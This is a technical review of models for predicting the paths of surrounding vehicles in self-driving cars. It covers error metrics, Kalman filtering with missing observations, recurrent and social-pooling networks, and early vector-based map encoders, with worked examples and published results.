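# Predicting the movements of surrounding vehicles for self-driving cars: models, tests and failures when data are incomplete

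## What a trajectory predictor does and how its errors are measured

A trajectory predictor is software that estimates where the vehicles around a self-driving car will be over the next few seconds. The car needs this estimate to choose a safe path. The predictor gets its input from perception, which turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and follows each object over time. Its output goes to planning, which chooses the car's own path. The self-driving car is called the *ego vehicle*, and the vehicle whose future path it predicts is the *target vehicle*.

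Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second in the overtaking lane of a motorway. In the next lane, a van is catching up with a slow lorry. The perception system detects the van several times a second and adds each new position to the van's *track*, a time-stamped sequence of positions. The predictor takes the last few seconds of that track, the *observed history*, along with the histories of the lorry and other nearby vehicles. The van's driver may brake and stay behind the lorry, or may pull out in front of the ego vehicle. A good predictor outputs both paths with a probability for each, and the planner uses them to rule out any of its own paths that could end in a collision. Each extra second of warning gives the ego vehicle another 30 metres in which to slow down.

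In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) attribute the popularity of this division into modules to the ease with which engineers can interpret, validate and develop each part. Some newer systems learn all the steps together. UniAD, a research system described in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), combines tracking, prediction and planning in a single framework. Industry has moved the same way. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one large model that the robotaxi company can train end to end, from sensor data to driving. The model still outputs predictions of other road users' behaviour, and a separate layer on board the car checks the paths it generates for the ego vehicle. *ML at Waymo*, a set of slides by the head of the company's machine-learning platform (Tsui, 2026), also lists predictions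 for other road users among the model's outputs, next to driving actions. Engineers can therefore still extract and score a forecast, which they could not do if a system went from sensors to steering without producing one.

### The prediction task

Let X be everything the predictor receives, and Y the target's true positions y(1), y(2), … y(T) at T future moments. The last of these moments marks the *prediction horizon*. The predictor estimates P(Y | X), the probability distribution over future paths given the input.

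The input X varies between predictors. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) presents a neural network for motorways. The network's X contains 3 seconds of coordinates for the target and for vehicles in its own and the adjacent lanes, up to 90 feet (27 metres) ahead or behind. It predicts the next 5 seconds. Predictors for city streets need more context, so they usually also receive a map of the lanes and sometimes the state of the traffic lights. Of the two large urban benchmarks, Argoverse 2 provides 5 seconds of history and tests predictions of the next 6 seconds, while Waymo's provides about 1 second and tests predictions of the next 8.

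This definition assumes that perception has supplied a usable history. Often it has not, because a vehicle may be out of sensor range or hidden behind another object (*occlusion*). *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, therefore flags whether each time step has a valid measurement. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) instead scores only vehicles with complete tracks for the whole 11 seconds, so its scores exclude any vehicle that the recording car lost track of during that time.

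### Several futures, and several vehicles

One history can precede quite different futures. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left. Until the driver indicates or begins to steer, both are plausible. Predictors therefore output several alternative paths, called *modes*, each with a probability. Deo and Trivedi wrote this as a sum over manoeuvres m:

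P(Y | X) = Σₘ P(Y | m, X) · P(m | X)

The first factor is the spread of positions if the driver carries out the manoeuvre, and the second is the probability of that manoeuvre. The network used six manoeuvres: keeping lane, moving left or moving right, each with or without braking. Current benchmarks typically require K = 6 paths per target, with a confidence for each, and do not fix the manoeuvres in advance.

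When there are two or more target vehicles, a model can predict their movements separately or together. A *marginal* prediction gives each vehicle its own distribution, P(Y₁ | X) and P(Y₂ | X), without representing how their futures depend on each other. A *joint* prediction gives one distribution over the combined outcome, P(Y₁, Y₂ | X). If two cars reach a merge at the same moment, and each goes first in half of such cases, multiplying the marginal forecasts gives a 25% probability that both go first and crash, and another 25% that both give way. Real drivers usually avoid both outcomes, and a joint forecast can reflect this by putting 50% on each car going first while the other gives way.

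*MotionLM* (2023), which describes a model tested on both of Waymo's benchmark tasks, says that the marginal task requires six weighted paths for every target, while the interactive task requires six weighted *joint* futures for a labelled pair. Ettinger and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network to make each kind of forecast and tested it on interacting pairs. For vehicles, the best joint forecast was on average 3.81 metres from the true positions over 8 seconds, compared with 4.16 metres for the best marginal forecast. Over 3 seconds, both errors were 0.65 metres, perhaps because interactions take a few seconds to change where cars end up.

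### Errors of a single path

Write ŷ(t) for the predicted position and y(t) for the true one. (Notation varies, and Abdel Madjid and colleagues put the hat on the true path.) The usual score on motorway recordings is the root mean square error at a given moment t, taken over N targets:

RMSE(t) = √[ (1/N) Σₙ ‖ŷₙ(t) − yₙ(t)‖² ]

The double bars stand for straight-line distance in metres. Because the errors are squared, a few bad forecasts raise the RMSE a lot. If nine targets are 1 metre off and a tenth is 10 metres off, the mean error is 1.9 metres but the RMSE is 3.3 metres.

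Urban benchmarks mostly use average and final displacement error, without the squaring:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖

FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

Researchers average both the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) over all targets. The two are not interchangeable, because a forecast that drifts steadily away from the truth and ends 6 metres off has an FDE of 6 metres but an ADE of about 3 metres.

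All these scores share a defect when the future forks. Say a driver is about to overtake a slow vehicle, equally likely on the left or the right, and lanes are 3.5 metres wide. A forecast that commits to the left is perfect half the time and 7 metres wrong the other half, for a sideways RMSE of 4.9 metres. A forecast that the driver will stay in lane is always 3.5 metres wrong, so its RMSE is 3.5. The better score goes to the path that no driver in this example would take, straight into the back of the slow vehicle. Deo and Trivedi raised this objection to RMSE and added a measure of the whole distribution, the negative log-likelihood:

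NLL = −log P(Y | X) = −log Σₖ pₖ fₖ(Y)

Here pₖ is the probability of mode k, and fₖ(Y) is the probability density that mode k assigns to the path the target actually took. A lower NLL is better. The number has no physical meaning, but it can be used to compare a predictor with one mode to a predictor with six. At 5 seconds in Deo and Trivedi's test, their version with six manoeuvres had a worse RMSE than their single-mode version (4.52 against 4.37 metres) but a better NLL (4.22 against 4.51).

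### Errors of a set of paths

For a set of K paths, the standard approach is to score only the closest one:

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₖ(t) − y(t)‖

minFDE = minₖ ‖ŷₖ(T) − y(T)‖

Papers differ on which path counts as the best one in minADE. Ettinger and colleagues use the path with the smallest average error, while Shi and colleagues use the path with the smallest error at its endpoint. For joint forecasts, the minimum is taken over whole predicted scenes, so the score cannot combine one car's best path from the first scene with another car's best path from the fourth.

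The *miss rate* is the share of targets for which none of the K paths ends within 2 metres of the true endpoint. Waymo's benchmark replaces the 2-metre circle with a rectangle that is aligned with the target's heading and sized according to its speed. Abdel Madjid and colleagues instead use the term for the share of road users that perception and prediction overlooked. That share may be the more alarming number for a car with incomplete observations, and the usual miss rate does not count these road users.

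Choosing the closest path requires knowing the true future, which a car on the road does not know. Scoring only that path also makes results look better as K grows. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as they allowed their model more guesses, whether or not it gave those guesses sensible probabilities. Wilson and colleagues report that the method that won the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge had a minFDE of 1.36 metres with six paths and 4.61 metres with one.

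Argoverse's answer was to add a penalty for low confidence. As *Foresight in Motion* (2025) defines it, with p the probability that the model gave to its best path:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

The 2022 winner scored 1.92 on this measure, so its average penalty was 0.56. The path that turned out best typically had a probability of roughly 0.25, the value of p that would give this penalty if p were the same for every target.

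In the example of the van and the lorry, a model gives 80% to the van staying behind the lorry and 20% to it pulling out, and the van pulls out. The path that stays behind the lorry ends 6.0 metres from the van's true position (a lane's width to the side and nearly five metres too far back), and the path that pulls out ends 0.5 metres from it. The table compares this forecast with one that has the same two paths but the probabilities swapped. The NLL values are calculated for the endpoint only, using a normal distribution around each path's endpoint with a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction.

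| Score | 80% stays, 20% pulls out | 20% stays, 80% pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| minFDE | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Miss at 2 m | no | no |
| FDE of the most probable path | 6.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Brier-minFDE | 0.5 + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.14 | 0.5 + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.54 |
| NLL at the endpoint | 3.57 | 2.19 |

The two forecasts have the same minFDE and miss rate, but a planner that acts only on the most probable path would treat the lane as empty in one case and occupied by a van in the other. Their brier-minFDE scores differ by only 0.6, and the probability penalty in that measure can never exceed 1. The score would still be 1.14 if the 80% path had ended 60 metres from the truth instead of 6.

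Waymo's benchmark relies on a different measure, mean average precision (mAP). The evaluators pool the forecasts for all targets and sort them by confidence. A forecast counts as correct if it is the most confident one for its target to end inside the window around the true endpoint. From this ranking they compute precision (the share of forecasts that are correct) and recall (the share of targets that some forecast hits), and take the area under the precision-recall curve. They do this separately for each kind of movement, such as going straight or turning left, and average the results, so that rare manoeuvres count as much as common ones. In a variant called *soft mAP*, extra forecasts that end inside the same window do not count as errors. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge ranks its entries by soft mAP, averaged over 3, 5 and 8 seconds.

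Clustering several paths around the most likely outcome improves distance scores such as minFDE, while spreading them out improves window scores such as mAP. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) measured the size of this effect by training one network on Waymo's data to estimate the full distribution, then picking the six reported paths in two ways. Paths picked for distance had a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a soft mAP of 0.16, while paths picked for coverage had 1.33 metres and 0.50. Against the dozen other entries in the comparison, the same trained network came first or last on either score, depending only on which six paths were reported. A gap of a few centimetres between two published models may therefore reflect how each team chose its paths rather than what the models learned about traffic.

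### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Every score so far comes from an *open-loop test*, which compares predictions with a recording, so nothing the ego vehicle does changes the scene. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the van will stay put, the error is simply averaged with the others. In a *closed-loop test*, the predictions feed a planner that drives a simulated car. The same error makes the car hold its speed as the gap closes, and it then brakes hard or crashes. Closed-loop tests also reveal faults that open-loop benchmarks miss, because those benchmarks typically require only one forecast per target at a single moment. A car on the road forecasts continuously, and a prediction that flips between "stays" and "pulls out" from one instant to the next can disrupt planning even if each forecast is reasonable. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the predictor with the better open-loop accuracy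 did not always produce the better driving.

Most published evidence on trajectory predictors is open-loop, meaning that the predictions do not affect the traffic being predicted. It includes scores on recorded traffic, experiments in which researchers delete or corrupt part of the observed history, and tests on roads absent from the training data. In closed-loop simulation, a planner uses the predictions to drive a simulated car, so prediction errors can change what happens next. Other evidence comes from mathematical guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about traffic and sensors, and from recall and crash reports on fleets deployed on public roads.

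## Physical motion models and recurrent neural networks

The simplest way to forecast a vehicle's path is to estimate its current motion and assume it will continue unchanged. These methods, called physical or *kinematic* models, need no training data and very little computing power. Engineers used them long before neural networks, and researchers still compare new predictors against them.

### Constant velocity, acceleration and turn rate

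Take a vehicle at position (x₀, y₀) with speed v and heading ψ, the angle at which it points. Under the *constant-velocity* model, its position after t seconds is

x(t) = x₀ + v t cos ψ

y(t) = y₀ + v t sin ψ

The *constant-acceleration* model adds an acceleration a along the heading, so the distance travelled is v t + ½ a t² instead of v t. Neither model can follow a bend. The *constant-turn-rate* model keeps the speed fixed but lets the heading change by ω radians per second, which produces an arc of a circle. *Maritime Vessel Tracking* (2025), which applies the same geometry to ships, gives the equations as

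x(t) = x₀ + (v/ω) [sin(ψ + ωt) − sin ψ]

y(t) = y₀ + (v/ω) [cos ψ − cos(ψ + ωt)]

As the turn rate ω approaches zero, the arc straightens and the model becomes the constant-velocity model. A fuller version lets both speed and heading change. *Observable dynamics and coordinate systems for automotive target tracking* (2010) compares a vehicle under the constant-turn-rate model to an upright disc rolling on a flat surface, which is a fair approximation as long as the tyres hardly slip sideways.

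These assumptions fail quickly when a driver starts a new manoeuvre. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 4 m/s², it covers 20 × 3 − ½ × 4 × 3² = 42 metres in 3 seconds. A constant-velocity forecast puts it 60 metres ahead, so an ego vehicle following it would plan for a gap 18 metres longer than the real one. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second is turning at 0.2 radians per second, the straight-line forecast is about 9 metres out after 3 seconds.

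The errors grow with the square of time, so they are much smaller over short periods. The braking car is only 2 metres from its forecast position after 1 second. *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026) rates constant velocity a solid baseline for forecasts of up to a second.

Adding acceleration to the model could help in the braking example, but acceleration is hard to measure. An error of δa in the acceleration puts the forecast position off by ½ δa t², whereas an error of δv in the velocity puts it off by δv × t. If perception reports ten positions a second and the latest one is off by 5 centimetres, the velocity estimated from the last two positions is wrong by 0.5 m/s, or 3 metres over a 6-second forecast. The acceleration estimated from the last three is wrong by 5 m/s², or 90 metres over the same forecast. For this reason, *SANDO*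 (2026), a planner for moving among unknown obstacles, includes acceleration when it estimates an obstacle's current velocity but leaves it out of the forecast.

In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) predicted 6 seconds of movement in 24,984 test scenarios from Argoverse 2, a dataset of real traffic. With ten positions a second, the constant-velocity model had an average displacement error of 4.40 metres and the constant-acceleration model 10.24 metres. With only one position a second, the constant-acceleration error fell to 5.98 metres, because the same position errors distorted the estimated acceleration less when the positions were further apart in time.

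A constant-velocity model can estimate velocity in several ways. Gadzhiev and Morochko calculated it from the last two positions. When they instead used the mean velocity over the whole 5-second history, the error for vehicles in their validation data rose from 4.65 to 8.35 metres. A learned predictor can therefore look much better or worse depending on which version it is compared with.

### The Kalman filter and missing measurements

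Perception supplies noisy positions, but a motion model also needs velocity. The *Kalman filter*, an algorithm from around 1960, estimates velocity from the positions and calculates the uncertainty of the estimate. *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (Mercat, El Zoghby et al., 2019) describes a version for motorway traffic. Its state X holds the target vehicle's position and velocity in two directions, and a matrix P holds the variances and covariances of the errors in those four numbers. The filter alternates between predicting the state and correcting it with a new measurement.

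The *predict* step moves the state forward by one time step:

X ← A X

P ← A P Aᵀ + Q

The matrix A adds velocity × time to each position. Q is the extra uncertainty from unknown accelerations. The name "constant velocity" is slightly inaccurate, since the filter treats acceleration as random noise that averages zero.

When a measured position Z arrives, the *update* step corrects the estimate:

e = Z − H X

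K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

X ← X + K e

P ← P − K H P

H extracts the positions from the state, so e is the difference between the measured and predicted positions. R is the variance of the sensor's errors. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It moves nearly all the way if the prediction was much more uncertain than the sensor, and hardly at all if the sensor was much more uncertain. P links errors in position to errors in velocity, so if a van is measured further ahead than predicted, its estimated speed also rises.

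Mercat and colleagues ran both steps over 3 seconds of history, then ran only the predict step 25 times, advancing 0.2 seconds each time. This gave a 5-second forecast of the path, with an ellipse of uncertainty around each point. They fitted Q and R to recorded traffic, and the average ellipses closely matched the actual spread of the errors.

A missing measurement needs no special treatment, because the filter already has a step that works without one. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, write this with a variable γ, equal to 1 if the measurement arrived and 0 if it did not:

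X ← X + γ K e

P ← P − γ K H P

They derived the rule by inserting a dummy measurement with variance σ² and letting σ² go to infinity. A measurement with infinite noise carries no information, so its gain is zero and the update disappears. Given the model's assumptions, skipping the update gives the best possible estimate, and the filter can do this for any pattern of gaps.

Suppose the filter's estimates of the van's position and speed have standard deviations of 0.2 metres and 0.5 m/s, with unrelated errors, and Q allows for random accelerations of 1 m/s² that change every 0.2 seconds. If the van then disappears behind the lorry, the standard deviation of its position along the road grows to 0.6 metres after 1 second and 1.25 metres after 2. If a sensor accurate to 0.3 metres detects the van again after those 2 seconds, the estimated position moves about 95% of the way to the measurement,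 compared with 36% after a single ordinary time step.

The growing uncertainty covers only the accelerations that Q allows for. If the van brakes at 4 m/s² throughout the 2-second gap, it ends up 8 metres behind its forecast position, more than six standard deviations away. Sinopoli and colleagues also proved that, in systems whose errors multiply from step to step, the expected uncertainty grows without limit if measurements arrive too rarely. Errors in a constant-velocity model don't multiply in this way. However, the proof assumes that each measurement is lost independently, whereas a lorry blocks the view for many steps in a row.

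A neural network has no built-in equivalent of the skipped update. During training it learns what a normal input looks like, including the time between positions. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained a small recurrent network (explained below) on 5-second histories with ten positions a second, then tested it on sparser ones. The network could accept a sequence of any length, but its forecasts were useless unless the gaps were filled first. The table gives average displacement errors in metres.

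| Predictor | 5 positions a second | 2 a second | 1 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 4.47 | 4.71 | 5.09 |
| Network trained at the sparser rate | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.75 |
| Network trained at 10 a second, gaps filled by straight-line interpolation | 3.12 | 3.47 | 4.18 |
| Same network, gaps filled by repeating the last position | 7.44 | 14.89 | 15.12 |
| Same network, gaps left out | 17.26 | 34.02 | 38.19 |

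With two positions a second and the missing ones not filled in, each step covers five times the usual distance, so the car appears to be going five times as fast. Repeating the last position makes the car appear to stand still for four steps and then jump forward. Interpolation avoids both problems, but it needs a measurement on each side of the gap. Every history in this experiment ended with a fresh position, so there was always a later measurement to interpolate to. If a vehicle is out of sight at the moment of the forecast, the system must extrapolate its position instead, and a Kalman filter is the obvious candidate for this.

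### Combining models, following the car ahead and recognising manoeuvres

No single motion model suits every moment of a drive. An *interacting multiple model* filter therefore runs several Kalman filters side by side, one per motion model. At each step it gives more weight to the filters that best fit the latest measurement, allowing for some probability that the vehicle has switched from one kind of motion to another. *How would surround vehicles move?* (Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi, 2018) combines constant-velocity, constant-acceleration and constant-turn-rate filters in this way. The combined filter can adapt to a manoeuvre only after it has begun.

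Anticipating requires some account of why drivers change speed. The *Intelligent Driver Model*, which the physicists Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000, computes a driver's acceleration from the gap to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s is the actual gap, and s\* is the gap the driver wants. This desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a time gap T, and a term that grows with the closing speed Δv. The constants a and b are the driver's usual acceleration and comfortable braking.

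Consider a van travelling at 30 m/s, 80 m behind a lorry travelling at 24 m/s. With a desired speed v₀ = 33 m/s, minimum gap s₀ = 2 m, time headway T = 1.5 s, maximum acceleration a = 1 m/s² and comfortable deceleration b = 1.5 m/s², the Intelligent Driver Model forecasts that the van will brake at about 2 m/s², even if it has kept a steady speed so far. If the perception system has missed the lorry, the term for the vehicle ahead drops out and the model forecasts a gentle acceleration of 0.3 m/s². The model covers only movement along a lane, so it cannot forecast that the van will pull out.

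*Manoeuvre classification* estimates which manoeuvre a driver is making. Deo and colleagues sorted motorway driving into ten manoeuvres relative to the ego vehicle: four ways of passing it, two of overtaking, two of cutting in and two of drifting into its lane. They trained a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model of a process that moves through unobserved stages, for each manoeuvre and compared how well the ten models explained the last few seconds of a vehicle's track. The training snippets came from every part of a manoeuvre, because on the road the start of another driver's lane change is unknown. They also fitted a separate distribution of future paths to each manoeuvre, because cut-ins and overtakes are rare and a single model fitted to all traffic would represent them poorly. Finally, they compared the most likely manoeuvres of all the vehicles and favoured combinations that could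 physically happen together.

### Recurrent encoder-decoders

Those systems relied on researchers to choose the features and stages. A *recurrent neural network* learns its own. It processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. The usual type in trajectory prediction was the *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, which also carries a second list, the memory c:

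c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g

h(t) = o ⊙ tanh c(t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. At every step, the network computes f, i, o and g from the new position and the previous hidden state. The entries of f, i and o lie between 0 and 1 and act as gates. The gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, i sets how much of the new content g is added, and o sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state h. If an entry of f stays near 1, information from early in the history, such as a small drift to the left, can remain in memory until the end.

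In an *encoder-decoder*, one LSTM processes the observed history, and its final hidden state is a fixed-length summary. Deo and Trivedi's motorway network compresses 3 seconds of positions into 64 numbers. A second LSTM then predicts future positions from the summary. At each time step, it outputs five numbers that define a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution: the mean and standard deviation in each direction, and the correlation between the two directions.

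An encoder-decoder that receives only the target's own track has no information about the vehicles around it. In Deo and Trivedi's tests, such a network had an error of 6.27 metres at 5 seconds, hardly better than the 6.68 metres of a constant-velocity filter. Most of the improvement over the filter came from adding the tracks of neighbouring vehicles.

### Social pooling

Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, found a way to add them for pedestrians in crowds. They gave each person an LSTM, with the same weights for everyone, and let the networks exchange hidden states at every time step. For person i, the exchange works like this:

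1. Lay a square grid over the ground, centred on person i.
2. Put each neighbour's latest hidden state into the cell where that neighbour is standing, and add up the states that share a cell.
3. Compress the filled grid into a shorter list of numbers and feed it to person i's LSTM, along with the person's current position.
4. Compute a Gaussian for the next position from the new hidden state.

Step 2, the *social pooling*, is in symbols

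Hᵢ(m, n) = Σⱼ 1ₘₙ[xⱼ − xᵢ, yⱼ − yᵢ] hⱼ(t−1)

where 1ₘₙ is 1 if neighbour j stands in cell (m, n) and 0 otherwise. The pooled states can carry information about how each neighbour has been moving as well as where it is. There is no separate decoder. After the last observation, the same LSTM continues, taking its own predicted positions as input, so an early mistake affects every later step.

Alahi and colleagues observed people for 3.2 seconds and predicted their paths over the next 4.8. Averaged over five sets of recordings, the LSTM's final error was 0.61 metres with social pooling, which takes neighbours into account, and 0.98 without it. A linear Kalman filter had a final error of 0.97 metres, so the LSTM without social pooling was no better at the endpoint than a straight-line method. An older model with hand-written rules of attraction and repulsion between people had a final error of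 0.60 metres. The LSTM with social pooling only matched this, but its average error over the whole path was clearly lower.

Deo and Trivedi adapted the idea to motorways. Their grid follows the lanes, with 3 columns for the target's lane and its neighbours and 13 rows spaced 15 feet (4.6 metres) apart, about one car length. They replaced the compression in step 3, which treated each cell as unrelated to the next, with two *convolutional* layers. These slide the same small filter over the whole grid, so what the network learns about a car two lengths ahead also helps with a car three lengths ahead. A *max-pooling* layer then keeps the largest value in each small patch, so the output depends less on exactly which cell a car occupies. The network combines this output with the encoding of the target's own history.

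To test this reasoning, they removed every training example with a car in an odd-numbered cell of the target's lane, and every test example with a car in an even-numbered one. The test scenes then resembled the training scenes but never repeated their layouts. The error of the older pooling method rose almost to that of a network given no information about neighbouring cars, while the error of the convolutional version rose much less.

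Neither design distinguishes an empty cell from an unobserved one. If the lorry is out of sight, its cell contains the same zeros as clear road, and nothing in the network's input indicates that the van behind the lorry will brake.

### Six manoeuvres and a mixture of Gaussians

Deo and Trivedi used fixed rules to label the recordings with their six manoeuvres. A vehicle counts as changing lanes from 4 seconds before it crosses the line until 4 seconds after. It counts as braking if its average speed over the next 5 seconds is below 0.8 times its current speed. A vehicle that slows steadily from 20 m/s must therefore decelerate at more than 1.6 m/s² to count as braking.

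The network separately estimates the probabilities of the lateral class (the choice of lane) and the longitudinal class (braking or not), then multiplies them. If it gives 30% to moving left and 40% to braking, "move left while braking" gets 12%. The decoder then runs once for each combination, with a code for the manoeuvre attached to its input. It produces five numbers for each of 25 steps, or 750 numbers across the six manoeuvres. These describe a *Gaussian mixture* made up of six sequences of ellipses, where each sequence has a probability.

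The natural way to train such a model would be to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the whole mixture. But a recording contains only the manoeuvre that the driver actually made, m\*, so Deo and Trivedi minimised

L = −log P(m\* | X) − log P(Y | m\*, X)

The first term is large when the network gave the real manoeuvre a low probability. The second scores the path for that manoeuvre alone, so the training does not pull the lane-keeping path towards drivers who changed lanes. With errors dx and dy, standard deviations σx and σy, and correlation ρ, a single time step contributes

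[dx²/σx² + dy²/σy² − 2ρ dx dy/(σx σy)] / [2(1 − ρ²)] + ln(σx σy √(1 − ρ²)) + ln 2π

The error term of the loss grows when a wrong forecast has a small ellipse, and the logarithm term grows with the size of the ellipse even when the forecast is right. For a given set of forecast errors, the loss is therefore lowest when the ellipses are about as large as the typical error.

In one example, the cars ahead were slowing while the target still held its speed, and the network forecast that the target would brake. No single-vehicle motion model can make this forecast. But when a driver brakes for something that is not in the grid, such as debris on the road, the network can predict it no better than a Kalman filter can.

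### What replaced them, and where they remain

Recurrent designs are now mostly of historical interest as complete predictors. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the change from LSTMs to graph neural networks, which pass information along links between vehicles and lanes, and then to transformers, which weigh all parts of a scene against each other at once. These newer models can use a detailed map and need no fixed grid.

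Older methods are still used as baselines, and they sometimes outperform neural networks. Gadzhiev and Morochko's LSTM had an error 27–30% lower than constant velocity for vehicles, but its error for pedestrians was higher at every sampling rate, by 8% at ten positions a second and 24% at one. Pedestrians made up only about 6% of the test scenarios, so a network trained mainly on cars may have learned little about them. The LSTM received no map and no data on neighbours, and about 81% of its forecasts ended more than 2 metres from the true position even at the full rate, so a planner could not have used it as it stood. *AdaPTwin* (2026), a system that uses vehicle forecasts to manage radio networks, compared a transformer with an LSTM and a constant-velocity Kalman filter on urban traffic in Chongqing. The filter had the largest final error, which the paper attributes to curved movements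 at complex junctions.

Physical models are also used alongside learned ones. Xiong and colleagues report that engineers widely use them for distant vehicles and collision warnings. According to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, includes predictors for a vehicle on a single lane and for obstacles that do not follow lanes, and later versions added more advanced learned models. Motion models can also change the ground-truth data. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrects the labelled positions of vehicles partly by penalising movements that depart from constant turn rate and acceleration.

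Hybrid models combine a physical motion model with a neural network. Mercat and colleagues used an LSTM to supply the acceleration command in a Kalman filter's predict step, so the state remained an ordinary position and velocity. *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a network predicts acceleration and turn rate for each future moment and a motion model with no learned parameters converts them into positions.

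In *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates*, Kim and Kong (2026) corrected the output of Trajectron++, a 2020 predictor that encodes histories with recurrent networks, without changing the trained model. From the target's track, an extended Kalman filter (a version for curved motion) generated five more paths, one each for steady speed, acceleration, braking, a left turn and a right turn. A small network then computed a weighted average of the six paths. On nuScenes, another urban dataset, the average displacement error fell from 0.90 to 0.78 metres.

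The steady-speed path was the best of the six in 50% of cases and the Trajectron++ path in only 23%, even though Trajectron++ was better on average. A selector that always chose the best path would have had an error of 0.50 metres. But the gain was much smaller with other predictors, between 0.45% and 2% for the three that Kim and Kong tried. Averaging paths can also produce a forecast between them that no driver would follow, as in the earlier overtaking example. Every test vehicle had a complete history, so the experiment did not test whether the physical paths help when observations are missing.

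Another possible hybrid cleans a noisy history with a Kalman filter before passing it to a modern network. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) tested this on two learned predictors, DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, with the kind of position noise found in radio messages between vehicles. At a noise level of 5 metres, the minFDE with six paths was about 3.0 metres for DeMo++ and 9.8 metres for Forecast-MAE. Retraining both models on data with no more than 2 metres of noise reduced the errors to about 1.5 and 1.8 metres.

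## Graph, attention and generative models

Deo and Trivedi's grid suits motorways, where lanes run side by side. At a city junction, lanes cross, merge and curve, and a driver's options depend on where each lane leads. Predictors for cities therefore need both the road layout and the vehicles' tracks, encoded so that a network can process them together.

### From images to vectors

Early predictors for city traffic used a convolutional network to process software-drawn images of the scene from above, with coloured lanes and a box for each vehicle. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2020) built a predictor of this kind as a baseline for *VectorNet*. On the team's own dataset, each image had 400 × 400 pixels and covered 100 metres. Ten images showed the last second of traffic, so the input for each scene was 4.8 million numbers.

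Shrinking the map image's pixels from 1 metre to 25 centimetres wide cut the forecast error after 3 seconds from 1.32 to 1.16 metres, but needed 16 times as much arithmetic. Each convolutional filter also covers only a small patch, so a network can miss a junction further down the road. When Gao and colleagues gathered image features along the target's whole observed path, instead of only around its latest position, the error fell to 1.00 metre. Drawing the map as an image also loses information and leaves parts of the image with no useful content, according to *Vectorized Representation Dreamer (VRD)* (2024).

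VectorNet skips the picture. It turns every lane edge, crosswalk and vehicle track into a *polyline*, a chain of short straight pieces, and describes each piece with a vector:

v = [start, end, attributes, j]

Each vector's start and end are coordinates relative to the target's latest position. Its attributes include the object type, speed limit or time, and j identifies its polyline. An average scene had 205 map vectors and 590 track vectors.

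The network first processes each polyline separately:

vᵢ′ = [ g(vᵢ) ; maxⱼ g(vⱼ) ]

Here g is a small network with the same weights for every piece, max takes the largest value of each entry over the pieces in the polyline, and the semicolon joins the two lists. This gives every piece a summary of the whole polyline. After three rounds, a final max reduces the polyline to a single list of numbers. The polylines then exchange information through attention, which the next part explains.

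On Argoverse 1, the 2019 predecessor of Argoverse 2, VectorNet's error after 3 seconds was 3.67 metres, compared with 4.49 for the best image-based network. On the team's own data, both errors were 1.00 metre, perhaps because many of the vehicles there were parked or waiting. VectorNet used 0.041 billion operations per target, while the image network used 10.56 billion per image, but a single image centred on the ego vehicle can cover every target in it. The image network therefore needs more than 250 times as many operations as VectorNet for one vehicle, but only about nine times as many for 30.

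Gao and colleagues also measured how much each input helped. On Argoverse 1, without the training exercise described below, the error was 5.24 metres with only the target's own track, 3.94 with the map added, and 3.84 with the other vehicles added too. In Deo and Trivedi's motorway tests, most of the gain came from neighbouring vehicles, but their network had no map, and a map would have added little on straight lanes.

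During training, Gao and colleagues hid randomly chosen polylines and made the network reconstruct them from the rest of the scene. This lowered the error from 3.84 to 3.67 metres. The exercise resembles occlusion, but they used it to teach the network how the parts of a scene relate to each other, and they did not hide anything in the test scenes.

### Message passing and attention

VectorNet connects every polyline to every other, whereas a *lane graph* links each piece of lane only to the pieces a car could reach from it. LaneGCN, a 2020 predictor, builds such a graph from the map. *LaneRCNN* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives each vehicle its own small lane graph, which encodes the vehicle's past movement and the lanes around it. These small graphs exchange information through one graph of the whole scene.

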